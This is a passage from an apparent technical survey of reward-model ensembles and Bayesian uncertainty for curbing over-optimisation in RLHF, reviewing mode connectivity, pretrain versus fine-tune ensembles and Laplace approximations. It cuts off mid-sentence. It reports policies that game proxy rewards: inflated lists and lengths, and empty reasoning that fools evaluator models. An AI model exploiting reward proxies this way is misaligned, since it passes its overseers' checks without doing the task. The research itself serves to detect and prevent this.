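Missing a mode leads to more over-optimisation when the mode has substantial posterior probability, when it scores responses the policy can reach lower relative to other responses to the same prompt, and when the gold reward also ranks those responses lower. The correction from including the mode must also be large enough to change what the policy does.

How much a missed mode changes the policy depends on the KL penalty coefficient $\kappa$. Under the closed form for the optimal policy, the penalised rewards in the example multiply the odds of the suspect response against the dull one by $e^{1/\kappa}$ for the confined ensemble and by $e^{-2/\kappa}$ for the full posterior. At $\kappa = 1$ these factors are 2.7 and 0.14, a twentyfold difference. At $\kappa = 10$ they are 1.11 and 0.82, so the missed mode hardly matters. Missing a mode also does no harm if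 the policy stays among responses on which the modes agree.

Missing a mode can even help. If the missed mode wrongly gives a good response a low score, including it would have lowered that response's penalised reward. Including a mode can also lower the penalised reward when that mode scores the response higher. If the missed mode scores the response at 7 instead of −3, the full posterior has a mean of 3 and the same variance of 4.09, and the variance rule at $\lambda = 0.5$ lowers the penalised reward from 1.955 to 0.955, because it penalises variance even when the variance comes from a possible higher score. The exact rule with $b = 1$ instead raises the effective reward slightly, to 2.18. Afrin and Shihab point out that estimating errors common to every mode requires information from outside the ensemble.

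The average loss from a missed mode can be small while the risk is large. In the example, if the weights of 0.8 and 0.2 are right, the suspect response has an expected true reward of 1.0, the same as the dull one. A policy that chooses it loses nothing on average, though its proxy reward is too high by 1. But the mode covers every prompt, so 0.2 is the chance that all responses of this kind are bad, not the share of them that will be. If they are bad, optimisation will already have made them common.

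## Whether reward models trained from one network share a basin

Ensembles whose members start from separate random weights do reach different modes. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) showed this with image classifiers in *Deep Ensembles*. They measured the cosine similarity between two networks' weight vectors and the share of test images that the networks labelled differently. Networks from different random starts reached similar accuracy, but their weight vectors were almost perpendicular, and they disagreed about many more images than snapshots from a single training run did.

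Fort and colleagues then looked for new functions close to a trained network. They moved its weights in random directions, switched off random units, and drew new weights from Gaussian distributions fitted to the weights from late in training. Some of these samples lay far from the original weights, but their predictions stayed close to the original network's. Independent runs still disagreed more on unfamiliar inputs. Networks trained on images of animals and vehicles were tested on photographs of house numbers, and their disagreement was measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when all the predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.384 for independent runs, 0.153 for snapshots from one run, and 0.034 for samples from the simplest Gaussian.

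So ensembles trained from scratch cover more than one mode, but it is more plausible that a fine-tune ensemble covers only one. A seed changes both the initial weights and the order of the training data. When Fort and colleagues varied the two separately, the initial weights produced more of the diversity, and members of a fine-tune ensemble share nearly all of their initial weights. A shared start also limited diversity in an MCMC method designed to move between modes by repeatedly raising and lowering its step size. Networks from different cycles of one run differed less than independently trained networks did.

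Fort and colleagues use "mode" to mean a distinct function, which need not be a separate peak of the posterior. The loss rises steeply along the straight line between two of their independent solutions. But they also built curved paths between solutions along which the loss stayed low while the predictions changed.

### Averaging the weights of reward models

A standard test of whether two trained networks share a basin is to blend their weights. Let $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ be the two sets of weights and $L$ the loss. The *loss barrier* is the largest amount by which the loss on the straight line between them exceeds the same blend of the two end losses:

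$$B = \max_{0 \le \lambda \le 1} \Big\{ L\big((1-\lambda)\phi_1 + \lambda\phi_2\big) - \big[(1-\lambda)L(\phi_1) + \lambda L(\phi_2)\big] \Big\}$$

The networks have *linear mode connectivity* if $B$ is close to zero. Independently trained networks of ordinary width usually fail this test badly. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (Lion, Noci and colleagues, 2024) reports that five image classifiers averaged 73% accuracy on a 100-class task, while random weighted averages of their parameters reached about 5%.

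Reward models fine-tuned from a shared network pass this test. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small language models to score summaries of Reddit posts, using preference labels from a larger language model. They then blended pairs of reward models and tested the blends on 92,000 comparisons between summaries from other policies. Instead of loss, they measured pairwise accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the preferred summary gets the higher score. One pair was two snapshots from the same run. The other pairs came from separate runs that differed in data order, learning rate, or the supervised fine-tuning checkpoint they started from. The blends were at least as accurate as the corresponding weighted average of the two original models' accuracies, and all the accuracies lay between about 75.8 and 76.5%.

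Averaging the weights of more than two reward models also worked, which is the most direct evidence that reward models fine-tuned from one network share a basin. Ramé and colleagues trained one policy against the average of six reward models and another against the best single one. The labelling model preferred the first policy's summaries 79.4% of the time. If the six had sat in separate basins, with high loss between them, their average would have been useless as a reward. Over-optimisation still occurred. The score from a larger, separately pretrained reward model eventually collapsed, though later when the average included more models.

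The set-up did favour that outcome. Ramé and colleagues started all the reward models from the same scoring layer, which they had already fitted on frozen features, and kept the differences in training settings mild to preserve connectivity. The fine-tune ensembles of Coste and colleagues start from different scoring layers.

Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, varied the starting point more. They fine-tuned T5 on two language-understanding tasks, adding different random noise to the pretrained weights before each run. The resulting networks were still linearly connected, as were networks trained on separate halves of a dataset. This suggests that different scoring layers would not be enough to put fully fine-tuned reward models in separate basins, although the study did not test reward models.

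Adapters, which are small trainable modules inserted into an otherwise frozen network, behaved differently. When Qin and colleagues trained two sets of adapters from different random starts, performance dropped sharply midway along the straight line between the trained weights, although a curved path with no such drop also existed. An ensemble of reward models that share a pretrained network and differ only in their adapters might therefore span several basins.

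### Different functions in one basin

Two reward models can share a basin and still disagree. Let $\bar\phi$ be the midpoint between their weights, let $\delta$ be half the difference, and let $g$ be the gradient of a response's score with respect to the weights at the midpoint. If the two are close together, their scores for the response are approximately

$$r(\bar\phi + \delta) \approx r(\bar\phi) + g \cdot \delta, \qquad r(\bar\phi - \delta) \approx r(\bar\phi) - g \cdot \delta$$

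The mean of the two scores is $r(\bar\phi)$, the score from the averaged weights. Ramé and colleagues use this kind of expansion to explain why averaging weights and averaging scores gave nearly the same accuracy in their tests. But the variance of the two scores is $(g \cdot \delta)^2$, and the argument does not imply that this is small. It can be near zero on the training comparisons and large on a response unlike those in the comparisons.

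The linear reward model is the extreme case because its loss is convex, so the barrier between any two sets of weights is zero or less, however much the two models disagree. In the earlier example, the annotators' preferred answer was always one unit longer and one unit better sourced. A reward model with weights $(2, 0)$ on length and sources and another with weights $(0, 2)$ both score the preferred answer 2 higher, and so does their average, $(1, 1)$. But the first model gives an answer with one unit of length and no sources a score of 2, while the second gives it 0.

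Ramé and colleagues' own results suggest that reward models in the same basin learn different features. In one experiment they swapped a quarter of the training labels. Averaging two reward models' weights produced a model that reproduced the swapped labels less often than the average of their scores did, and was more accurate on summaries from other policies. They explain this with a simplified two-layer model in which each run learns feature $j$ with probability $p_j$. When the scores of many runs are averaged, the feature's contribution is proportional to $p_j$. When the weights are averaged, it is proportional to $p_j^2$, because averaging dilutes the feature once in each layer. A feature that one run in five learns is therefore scaled by 0.2 when scores are averaged and by 0.04 when weights are.

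Averaging does not reduce the weight of a feature that every run learns. Ramé and colleagues give the example of reward models that all rely on the length of a summary, and expect the average to do the same. An uncertainty penalty cannot detect this error because all the models share it. Ramé and colleagues also note that merging the models into one removes the disagreement that an ensemble could have used as a penalty.

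### How much variety one basin holds

Lion and colleagues deliberately built ensembles whose members share one basin. They trained an image classifier from scratch for 40 of its 190 epochs, then made five copies and finished training each with a different data order. Copies made at that stage all end up in the same basin. This setup is the closest image-classifier analogue of a fine-tune ensemble, with the 40 epochs standing in for pretraining. In another version, each copy also learned to imitate a different network from another basin, a technique called *distillation*. The table gives their results on the 100-class task, in percentage points. The second column compares random weighted averages of the members' weights with the members themselves, and the last column is the gain from averaging predictions.

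| Five-member ensemble | Averaged weights against members | Mean member accuracy | Ensemble accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent starts | −68.2 | 73.4 | 78.2 | 4.7 |
| One basin | +0.9 | 73.5 | 75.9 | 2.4 |
| One basin, distilled | +0.4 | 75.3 | 77.6 | 2.2 |
| Independent starts, distilled | −69.0 | 75.2 | 78.4 | 3.2 |

Restricting the ensemble to one basin removed about half of its gain, and measured diversity also fell as connectivity rose. Distillation then closed most of the accuracy gap to the independent ensemble. Lion and colleagues conclude that a single basin contains enough functional diversity to rival an ensemble drawn from several, but that ordinary training does not find it without information from other basins. They add that the results are less clear for vision transformers.

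Their results support a weaker conclusion about diversity. Distillation raised the mean accuracy of the single-basin members by 1.8 points and the accuracy of their ensemble by 1.6, so the improvement came entirely from better members and not from a larger gain from combining them. Lion and colleagues also distilled the independent ensemble to rule out that distillation improves any ensemble. Its accuracy barely changed, but its members improved by about as much as the single-basin ones. An uncertainty penalty depends on how much the members differ, and the single-basin ensembles still fell short in that respect.

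They also tried to move an existing independent ensemble into one basin by reordering hidden units. After they matched every network to one reference network, random averages of the weights were still 45 points less accurate than the individual networks. Aligning all five networks together reduced the gap only to 41 points. Earlier work had found good approximations all along the line between two reordered solutions, but evidently this can be true of pairs without the whole ensemble lying in one region.

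How much an ensemble loses by staying in one basin depends on how much basins differ on unfamiliar inputs. In *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023) trained five image classifiers from separate random starts. Their accuracies on familiar images ranged only from 74.25% to 74.46%, but loss on unfamiliar images varied widely between such networks. The researchers then used each network to detect unfamiliar images, setting the threshold to accept 95% of familiar ones. A detector that uses the network's internal features wrongly accepted between 46.58% and 84.70% of unfamiliar nature photographs, depending on the network.

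That range is an extreme case. A detector that used only the networks' outputs gave a range of 53 to 61% on the same photographs. A reward model's score is also an output, so this narrower range may be the better guide. In a further test, Fang and colleagues found that ensembles of independent networks detected unfamiliar images better than ensembles of samples taken from around a single network. Like Fort and colleagues, they drew those samples around a fully trained network, which probably understates how much networks in one basin can differ. Lion and colleagues make this objection to Fort's experiments, since their own copies separate much earlier in training.

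The work discussed here includes no comparable measurement for reward models. The classifier results suggest that an ensemble of models fine-tuned from one network captures some real disagreement but misses much more.

### Connectivity between wide networks

Networks can be linearly connected even without a shared starting point if they are wide enough. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, trained pairs of image classifiers independently and averaged their weights without reordering any units. For residual networks 32 times the usual width, the averaged network was only 2.7 percentage points less accurate than the originals. The loss barrier was also small, at 0.087, when they rescaled the outputs before converting them to probabilities.

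The two networks had not converged on one function. In a wide network trained with strong weight decay, only a small share of the units in each layer are active, and two independent networks mostly use different ones. Each network's weights then send the other's activations to roughly zero, so the averaged network runs both side by side. The output of layer $\ell$ is approximately

$$f_\ell\Big(x;\, \tfrac{\phi_1+\phi_2}{2}\Big) \approx \frac{1}{2^{\ell}}\Big(f_\ell(x;\phi_1) + f_\ell(x;\phi_2)\Big)$$

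Apart from the shrinking factor, this is an ensemble of the two networks. When Ito and colleagues cut the weight decay to a thirtieth, the units overlapped more and large barriers returned in the deeper networks.

Averaging two networks can therefore succeed because they are nearly alike, or because they are so different that they do not interfere. The accuracy test in WARM cannot separate these cases by itself, because it does not depend on the scale of the scores. The first case is much more likely for reward models because they share pretrained weights.

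Ryum and Kang (2026), in *Width Can Connect Posterior Means Without Connecting Bayesian Predictions*, trained wide image classifiers in which every weight has a Gaussian distribution with its own mean and standard deviation. They moved in a straight line from one such approximate posterior to another, and at each point they tested both the network that uses the mean weights and the averaged predictions of 128 networks sampled around it. As width grew, the barrier fell for the mean network but stayed large for the averaged predictions. At 32 times the usual width, sampling removed most of the mean network's accuracy at the midpoint.

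The cause is the same lack of interference. Suppose the midpoint input to a layer is $h_a + h_b$, one part from each network, and the layer's mean weights are $(M_a + M_b)/2$. If each network's weights ignore the other's activations, the output is $(M_a h_a + M_b h_b)/2$. When the two parts are perpendicular and similar in size, the input has twice the squared length of $h_a$, while the output has half the squared length of $M_a h_a$. The squared output per unit of squared input is therefore a quarter of its value at either end. The noise in the weights does not shrink, so it becomes four times as large relative to the signal. Ryum and Kang measured median ratios of 3.9 and 3.8 in their two widest sets of networks. Halving the standard deviations at the midpoint, with a smaller reduction towards the ends, removed most of the barrier.

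This affects whether a sampler could cross from one solution to the other. If the midpoint tolerates only half as much noise as the ends, the low-loss region is narrower there. A region half as wide in just 100 directions has about $10^{30}$ times less volume, so a chain would almost never pass through it. Two solutions could then be linearly connected and still behave as separate modes. This rough estimate goes beyond what Ryum and Kang tested. They caution that their standard deviations vary very little within a layer, and that training on the prior term alone produced almost the same values, so other posteriors may behave differently.

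Fine-tuned reward models should mostly escape this problem. Ryum and Kang expect the effect to fade when the units of two networks are aligned, because each network's weights then respond to the other's activations almost as they do to their own. Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights start out aligned. If they stay aligned, the region between them is broad as well as low in loss, and a sampler could explore it without jumping between modes. The sampler could find more disagreement than a handful of fine-tuned ensemble members would, but it would still miss any reward function that requires different pretrained features. Pretrain ensembles can reach some of those functions, and Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much that helps under optimisation.

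## Experiments that optimise against reward-model ensembles

The suspicion that a shared pretrained network weakens a reward ensemble goes back to an experiment that involved no policy. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) fine-tuned ensembles to predict which of two summaries of a Reddit post people would prefer. All members started from the same pretrained language model, each with its own randomly initialised scoring layer. To add variety, each member also trained on its own random half of the comparisons.

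Gleave and Irving first used the ensemble to choose which comparisons to label (active learning). They drew comparisons at random in batches of 16 and revealed the label of the one in each batch on which the members disagreed most, up to 4,096 labels. The resulting reward models were no more accurate than ones trained on randomly chosen comparisons. A similar method had helped earlier researchers in about three quarters of their robot-control and Atari tasks.

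The selection rule might have been at fault, so Gleave and Irving also tested the uncertainty estimates directly. They trained a reward model on all the human labels, treated its preference probabilities as the truth, and trained ensembles on labels drawn from those probabilities. This let them compare the variance of the members' predictions with the ensemble's actual error on each comparison. The rank correlation between the two was 0.25 with 3 members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. They suspected that the members were too similar because all had started from the same network, and suggested pretraining several smaller networks instead.

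The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a variance gives only the typical size of an error, not the error on a particular comparison. Suppose each error is drawn from a Gaussian whose variance the ensemble predicts exactly, and the logarithm of that variance has a standard deviation of 1 across comparisons. The rank correlation between the variance and the squared error would still be only about 0.45, and it would not change if every predicted variance were ten times too small. So the ensemble was a poor guide to which comparisons needed labels, but the experiment does not show whether it understated the uncertainty.

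### Fine-tune ensembles under optimisation

In 2023, Coste and colleagues optimised policies against fine-tune ensembles. A gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the experiment, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. Most of their ensembles had five members with 44 million parameters each, and the policy had 1.4 billion parameters.

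With best-of-$n$ selection, ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% over the average single reward model when the labels were clean, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of them were wrong. Taking the minimum or subtracting the variance prevented over-optimisation in both cases, but taking the mean did not when the labels were noisy.

In reinforcement learning, taking the ensemble's minimum reward or penalising its variance reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Coste and colleagues eliminated it by adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, which did not noticeably lower the gold reward. With a single reward model, they needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final gold reward considerably.

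They also tracked how much the members disagreed about the policy's responses. When the policy optimised the mean score, the variance nearly tripled with clean labels and grew about 2.5 times with noisy ones. When it optimised the penalised score with noisy labels, the variance grew by only about 20%. A fine-tune ensemble therefore detects some over-optimisation, as one would expect if a single basin contains different reward functions.

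The results depended little on the penalty weight $\lambda$, which bears on Hahami and colleagues' suggestion that a freely chosen $\lambda$ may compensate for badly calibrated variances. If an ensemble's variance is a quarter of the correct value for every response, multiplying $\lambda$ by four corrects the penalty. But if the variance is about right for most responses and far too low for the bad ones, no single $\lambda$ works for both. Coste and colleagues could not test whether a shared starting point causes this second kind of error, because every member of each ensemble came from the same pretrained network.

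### Varying the pretrained network

Eisenstein and colleagues did vary the pretrained network, and their experiments come closest of these to comparing one basin with several. They pretrained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), using a different seed each time to set the initial weights and the sample of web text. They then fine-tuned each network with five further seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

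The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, giving helpful replies in a dialogue, and summarising news articles without contradicting them. For the news task, the reward models trained on examples labelled by whether a statement follows from a passage, rather than on comparisons of summaries. The 25 models performed almost equally well on validation data. At the largest size, their accuracy on TL;DR averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

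To see what the two kinds of seed contribute, split the error that a reward model makes on a response into three parts:

$$e_{ij} = s + p_i + f_{ij}$$

Here $s$ is the error common to all the models, $p_i$ is the error from pretraining run $i$, and $f_{ij}$ is the error from fine-tuning seed $j$. Members of a fine-tune ensemble share $s$ and $p_i$, so their errors differ only in $f_{ij}$. In a pretrain ensemble, the errors also differ in $p_i$.

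Eisenstein and colleagues used one reward model to choose the best of $n$ responses and had the others score its choice. In the table below, the first column of numbers shows how much better the choice was than a random response, according to the model that chose it. The next two columns show how much that model overestimated the choice, according to models from the same pretraining run and then models from other runs. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows the share of the second overestimate that models from the same run did not detect. $n$ was 64 for TL;DR and 32 for dialogue.

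| Task and model size | Improvement | Overestimate, same run | Overestimate, other runs | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220M | 1.39 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 73% |
| TL;DR, 770M | 2.12 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 71% |
| TL;DR, 3B | 2.21 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 53% |
| Dialogue, 220M | 1.61 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 64% |
| Dialogue, 770M | 1.56 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 52% |
| Dialogue, 3B | 1.71 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 41% |

Models from one pretraining run therefore missed between two fifths and three quarters of an overestimate that models from other runs could detect. Eisenstein and colleagues stress that this gap does not disappear as the models grow. The missed share falls with size on both tasks, but three sizes are too few to predict it for much larger models.

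The pretraining run also affected which response a reward model scored highest. With 64 candidate summaries and the largest reward models, two models from the same pretraining run scored the same summary highest 43% of the time, compared with 26% for two models from different runs. During reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues regularly sampled five summaries per prompt and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak, and it was lower between models from different pretraining runs.

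### Gold reward and the two kinds of ensemble

Eisenstein and colleagues measured quality by how often a larger T5 reward model scored the optimised response above one from the original policy. On TL;DR, with the largest reward models, 64 responses per prompt and ensembles that averaged five scores, this win rate was 90.0% for pretrain ensembles, 87.3% for fine-tune ensembles and 85.3% for single reward models. On dialogue, with 32 responses per prompt, the rates were 81.6%, 80.5% and 77.9%.

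The judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may have shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those data. PaLM 2 also preferred the pretrain ensemble on TL;DR. On dialogue, its judgements showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble, but both beat single reward models.

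These gains came from averaging. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean lowered the pretrain ensemble's win rate slightly on TL;DR, from 90.0% to 89.5%, and by more on dialogue, from 81.6% to 79.7%. The subtraction helped only with smaller reward models on TL;DR, where the pretrain ensemble's win rate rose from 72.1% to 73.1% at the smallest size. Averaging five pretraining runs shrinks the $p_i$ part of the error, which improves the chosen response without any penalty for disagreement. The experiment therefore supports using more varied reward models, but is poor evidence that a larger uncertainty penalty would have helped. Optimisation was mild, at about 3.2 nats compared with 8.4 in Coste's experiment, and a penalty may matter more when the policy moves further from its starting point.

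Reinforcement learning moved the policy further. The next table shows the T5 judge's average score on TL;DR for policies trained on one reward model or on the mean of an ensemble. Each cell gives the score for a KL coefficient of 0.03, then for a weaker one of 0.01.

| Reward | 220M | 770M | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | −0.46, −1.78 | 1.51, 1.43 | 1.59, 1.73 |
| Fine-tune ensemble | −0.46, −1.31 | 1.66, 1.56 | 2.09, 2.36 |
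| Pretrain ensemble | −0.34, −0.82 | 1.85, 2.04 | 2.00, 2.37 |

With the smallest reward models, weakening the KL penalty lowered quality in every case, though least for the pretrain ensemble. At 770 million parameters, only the pretrain ensemble kept improving as the penalty weakened. At 3 billion, the two ensembles ended with equal scores when the mean was used, but with the median the pretrain ensemble still scored higher, at 2.43 to 2.21. Evaluation with PaLM 2 showed more over-optimisation than evaluation with the T5 judge, which suggests that the scores in the table are somewhat too high.

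On the news task, ensembles helped only slightly, and the pretraining seed made little difference. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that every reward model there rewarded the same simple strategy of writing very short summaries. If so, most of the error on that task would be $s$ in the formula.

### Pretraining seeds and posterior modes

Pretrain ensembles outperform fine-tune ensembles, which shows that fine-tune ensembles miss reward functions that fit the preference data about equally well but score optimised responses differently. Those functions need not be separate modes of one posterior.

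Fine-tuning from a particular pretrained network acts much like a prior centred on that network. Write $\phi_0$ for the pretrained weights. A fine-tune ensemble then approximates $p(r \mid D, \phi_0)$ for one value of $\phi_0$, while a pretrain ensemble roughly approximates an average over many:

$$p(r \mid D) = \int p(r \mid D, \phi_0)\, p(\phi_0 \mid D)\, d\phi_0$$

Pretrain ensembles would still be more varied even if each $p(r \mid D, \phi_0)$ had a single peak. In that case, a Markov chain that sampled $p(r \mid D, \phi_0)$ perfectly for one $\phi_0$ would not produce any of the extra variety, which comes from changing the prior.

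One could instead treat the pretraining text as part of the data and the whole network as unknown. The five pretrained networks might then lie near separate modes of a single posterior, but a sampler would have to explore everything that pretraining determines, not just the fine-tuning adjustments. The comparison is also imperfect because each network saw a different sample of web text, which accounts for part of the difference between them. Eisenstein et al. did not measure the loss along paths between the networks in weight space, so it is unknown whether high-loss regions separate them.

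### Errors that diversity did not remove

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for patterns that reinforcement learning had exaggerated even with a pretrain ensemble, using the mean score from 770-million-parameter reward models. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies contained a list. After training against the ensemble, about 50% of the model's replies did. On TL;DR, the summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest sequence of text they shared with the original post. The preferred summaries in the training data had been only slightly longer than the rejected ones. On the news task, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

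Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that all the members of the ensemble shared these errors. The evidence is good for the two summarisation tasks, where training against any single member produced the same habit. It is less clear for lists, which rose to about 50% for only three of the five members. The other two may have scored lists lower, in which case an uncertainty penalty could have discouraged lists, but the ensemble used the mean, which ignores disagreement. Alternatively, those two may also have given lists high scores, but the policies trained against them never learned to exploit this.

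A list is not necessarily a worse reply, either. The stronger reason for concern is that the preference labels did not support such a large change in style.

These habits are evidence of a substantial shared error $s$, which would remain in larger ensembles of the same kind. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a related result. If the members are independent draws whose average is the true reward, the gold reward of a policy trained on $k$ of them falls short of the best possible value by an amount that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{k}$. If their average is biased, the policy converges just as reliably to the one that is optimal for the biased reward.

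Even five independent draws from the posterior can easily miss a sizeable mode, so the experiment does not show whether a much more thorough sample would have included reward models that scored the long summaries lower. It does show that repeating pretraining, a compute-intensive way to add variety, was not enough.

### Ensembles that share more weights

Full reward models take a lot of memory, so other researchers have built ensembles whose members share most of their weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction to it:

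$$W' = W + BA$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ have far fewer entries than $W$. Each member has its own pair, in which $A$ starts with random values and $B$ with zeros, so every correction is zero when training begins.

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, trained five-member ensembles this way. As the policy moved away from its starting point, disagreement among the members rose quickly over the first 50 nats. After that, it did little to distinguish good responses from the over-optimised ones that appeared between about 50 and 100 nats. The main weakness was the timing of the uncertainty rather than its overall size, and a larger penalty would have punished the good responses too.

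Zhai and colleagues blamed a lack of variety among the members and added a training term that pushes their $A$ matrices to point in different directions. Disagreement then rose more gradually. In Qin and colleagues' earlier experiments, adapters with different random starts settled in regions separated by a sharp drop in performance. If LoRA modules do the same, the plain ensemble here may have spanned several basins in its small weight space and still lacked useful variety.

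A policy trained on the mean of the more varied ensemble still over-optimised it. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean prevented this in the summarisation task across four seeds. But Zhai and colleagues applied the preference loss to the average of the members' scores, so individual members did not have to fit the data on their own. If one member scores a response 5 too high and another scores it 5 too low, the average is unaffected. Disagreement between members may therefore be a useful warning sign, but it is not an estimate of posterior variance.

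Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, shared even more of the network between ensemble members. Their reward model was one network with three linear scoring layers, called heads, and they used the lowest of the three scores. They compared it with three separate 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, using a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. With a single reward model, gold reward rose and then fell, as usual. The three heads and the three separate models both did better, and reached similar gold rewards.

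This result is surprising if variety protects the policy. Once the shared network is fixed, each head is a linear reward model, and its posterior has a single mode under a Gaussian prior. Three separately fine-tuned models may add little variety beyond their scoring layers, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference, since it used one dataset and ensembles of only three. Ahmed and colleagues also trained the separate models for three epochs and the multi-head model for one, so the comparison was not exact. Their gold model came from the same family as the proxies, so it may not have detected errors the proxies shared.

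In a comparison described in *UMM-RM* (2025), by contrast, LoRA ensembles resisted over-optimisation better than ensembles of linear heads. Sharing nearly all parameters across ensemble members is still attractive because it takes so little computation. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) estimates reward variance from ten scoring heads on a frozen Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. If those heads are linear and trained with the same weight decay, their disagreement would mostly reflect incomplete training.

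### Experiments since 2025

The more recent experiments below use newer models, but none repeats Eisenstein's comparison of pretraining seeds. The direct evidence therefore still comes from 2023 and from reward models with at most 3 billion parameters.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested ensembles of four proxy reward models against a gold reward model built on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The proxies ranged from 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and the policy had 7 billion. The policy still over-optimised, whether its reward was the ensemble's lowest score or the mean score minus a variance penalty. Dai and colleagues attribute this to all the members overrating the same unfamiliar responses, but they inferred this from the outcome and did not measure the members' errors.

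They measured how accurately a single proxy compares unfamiliar responses. They trained a model to predict the next token in the reward model's training responses, and called a new response unsupported if it contained a token that this model ruled out. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons between supported responses, but only 58.1% between unsupported ones. Their method lowers the estimated value of unsupported tokens, and gold reward kept rising in their tests. The method detects unfamiliar responses without relying on disagreement between reward models, so it still works when they share an error.

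Disagreement between just two fine-tuned models can still expose severe errors. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained two reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 network, changing only the order of the data. On ordinary responses, the correlation between the models' disagreement and the gold reward was −0.05, so penalising disagreement would have added little except noise. Bukharin and colleagues then trained a policy to search for responses that the first model scored high and the second scored low, and among those responses the correlation was −0.70.

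For every test prompt, the search found a response that the first model rated above average and the 70-billion-parameter gold model rated almost two standard deviations below average. This did not require a second pretraining run. But the search looked for disagreement between the first and second models, so it could not find errors they shared. When Bukharin and colleagues instead trained a policy on the first model for three times the best number of steps, only about 1% of test prompts gave such a response. Comparing the two models could therefore reveal many serious errors, but not necessarily the ones that an ordinary training run exploits.

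The most varied ensemble in these experiments combined models from four families. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on school mathematics problems. To compute the reward, they asked four language models whether each answer was correct and averaged the log-probabilities of "Yes". One of the four was the model being trained, and the others were fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Accuracy rose at first but later collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the trained model had learned to produce empty patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators rated as correct.

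Averaging logarithms already gives considerable weight to a single low probability. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the average corresponds to a probability of only 0.31. Training therefore strongly favoured answers that no evaluator firmly rejected, and such answers existed even though the evaluators had different developers and pretraining data. These evaluators were language models answering a question, not reward models trained on human comparisons, so the result applies to reward models only by analogy. It is consistent with Afrin and Shihab's warning that different seeds or models may still make the same errors under optimisation.

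Rentschler and Roberts had more success when they added a little outside information. In runs where the model judged its own answers, they put the true answer in the evaluator's prompt for 1% of the training problems. This prevented the collapse, with only a slight loss of accuracy.

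## Bayesian reward models built around a single mode

A Gaussian approximation to the posterior needs only one trained reward model, whereas an ensemble needs several. It starts from the trained weights and estimates how far they could move before the fit to the data became noticeably worse. This range is used to calculate a variance for each response's reward. The approximation covers only one peak of the posterior. If it prevents over-optimisation as well as an ensemble does, missing modes may not be the ensemble's main weakness.

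### The Laplace approximation

The standard method of this kind, the Laplace approximation, first finds the weights $\hat\theta$ with the highest posterior probability. Ordinary training with weight decay finds them if each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $1/\lambda$.

The next step is to measure the curvature at the peak. The gradient there is zero, so close to the peak the log posterior is approximately quadratic:

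$$\log p(\theta \mid D) \approx \log p(\hat\theta \mid D) - \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top H\,(\theta-\hat\theta), \qquad H = -\nabla^2 \log p(D \mid \hat\theta) + \lambda I$$

The method then treats this quadratic as exact everywhere. Exponentiating it gives a Gaussian with mean $\hat\theta$ and covariance $S = H^{-1}$. The variance is larger in directions where the log posterior curves less.

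Finally, the uncertainty about the weights becomes uncertainty about a score. Let $g$ be the gradient of a response's score with respect to the weights at $\hat\theta$. A small change in the weights changes the score by about $g \cdot (\theta - \hat\theta)$, so

$$\mathrm{Var}\big[r(x,y)\big] \approx g^\top S\, g$$

A response's score has high variance if it is sensitive to weights that the data constrain only weakly. For a network with 70 million weights, $H$ would have almost five quadrillion entries, so practical versions hold most of the weights fixed.

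### The last-layer version

The simplest choice is to let only the scoring layer vary. The score is then $r = \theta \cdot f$, where $f$ is the list of features that the rest of the network produces, and the gradient $g$ is just $f$. The variance becomes $f^\top S f$, with

$$S = \Big(\lambda I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, d_i d_i^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

where $d_i$ is again the feature difference in comparison $i$, and $p_i$ is the fitted probability of the annotator's choice.

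Take the earlier example in which the answers in every pair differ by $d_i = (1,1)$ in length and sources. Suppose that the fitted reward model gives the longer, better-sourced answer a 72% chance of winning, which makes $p_i(1-p_i)$ about 0.2, and that $\lambda = 1$. With 100 comparisons,

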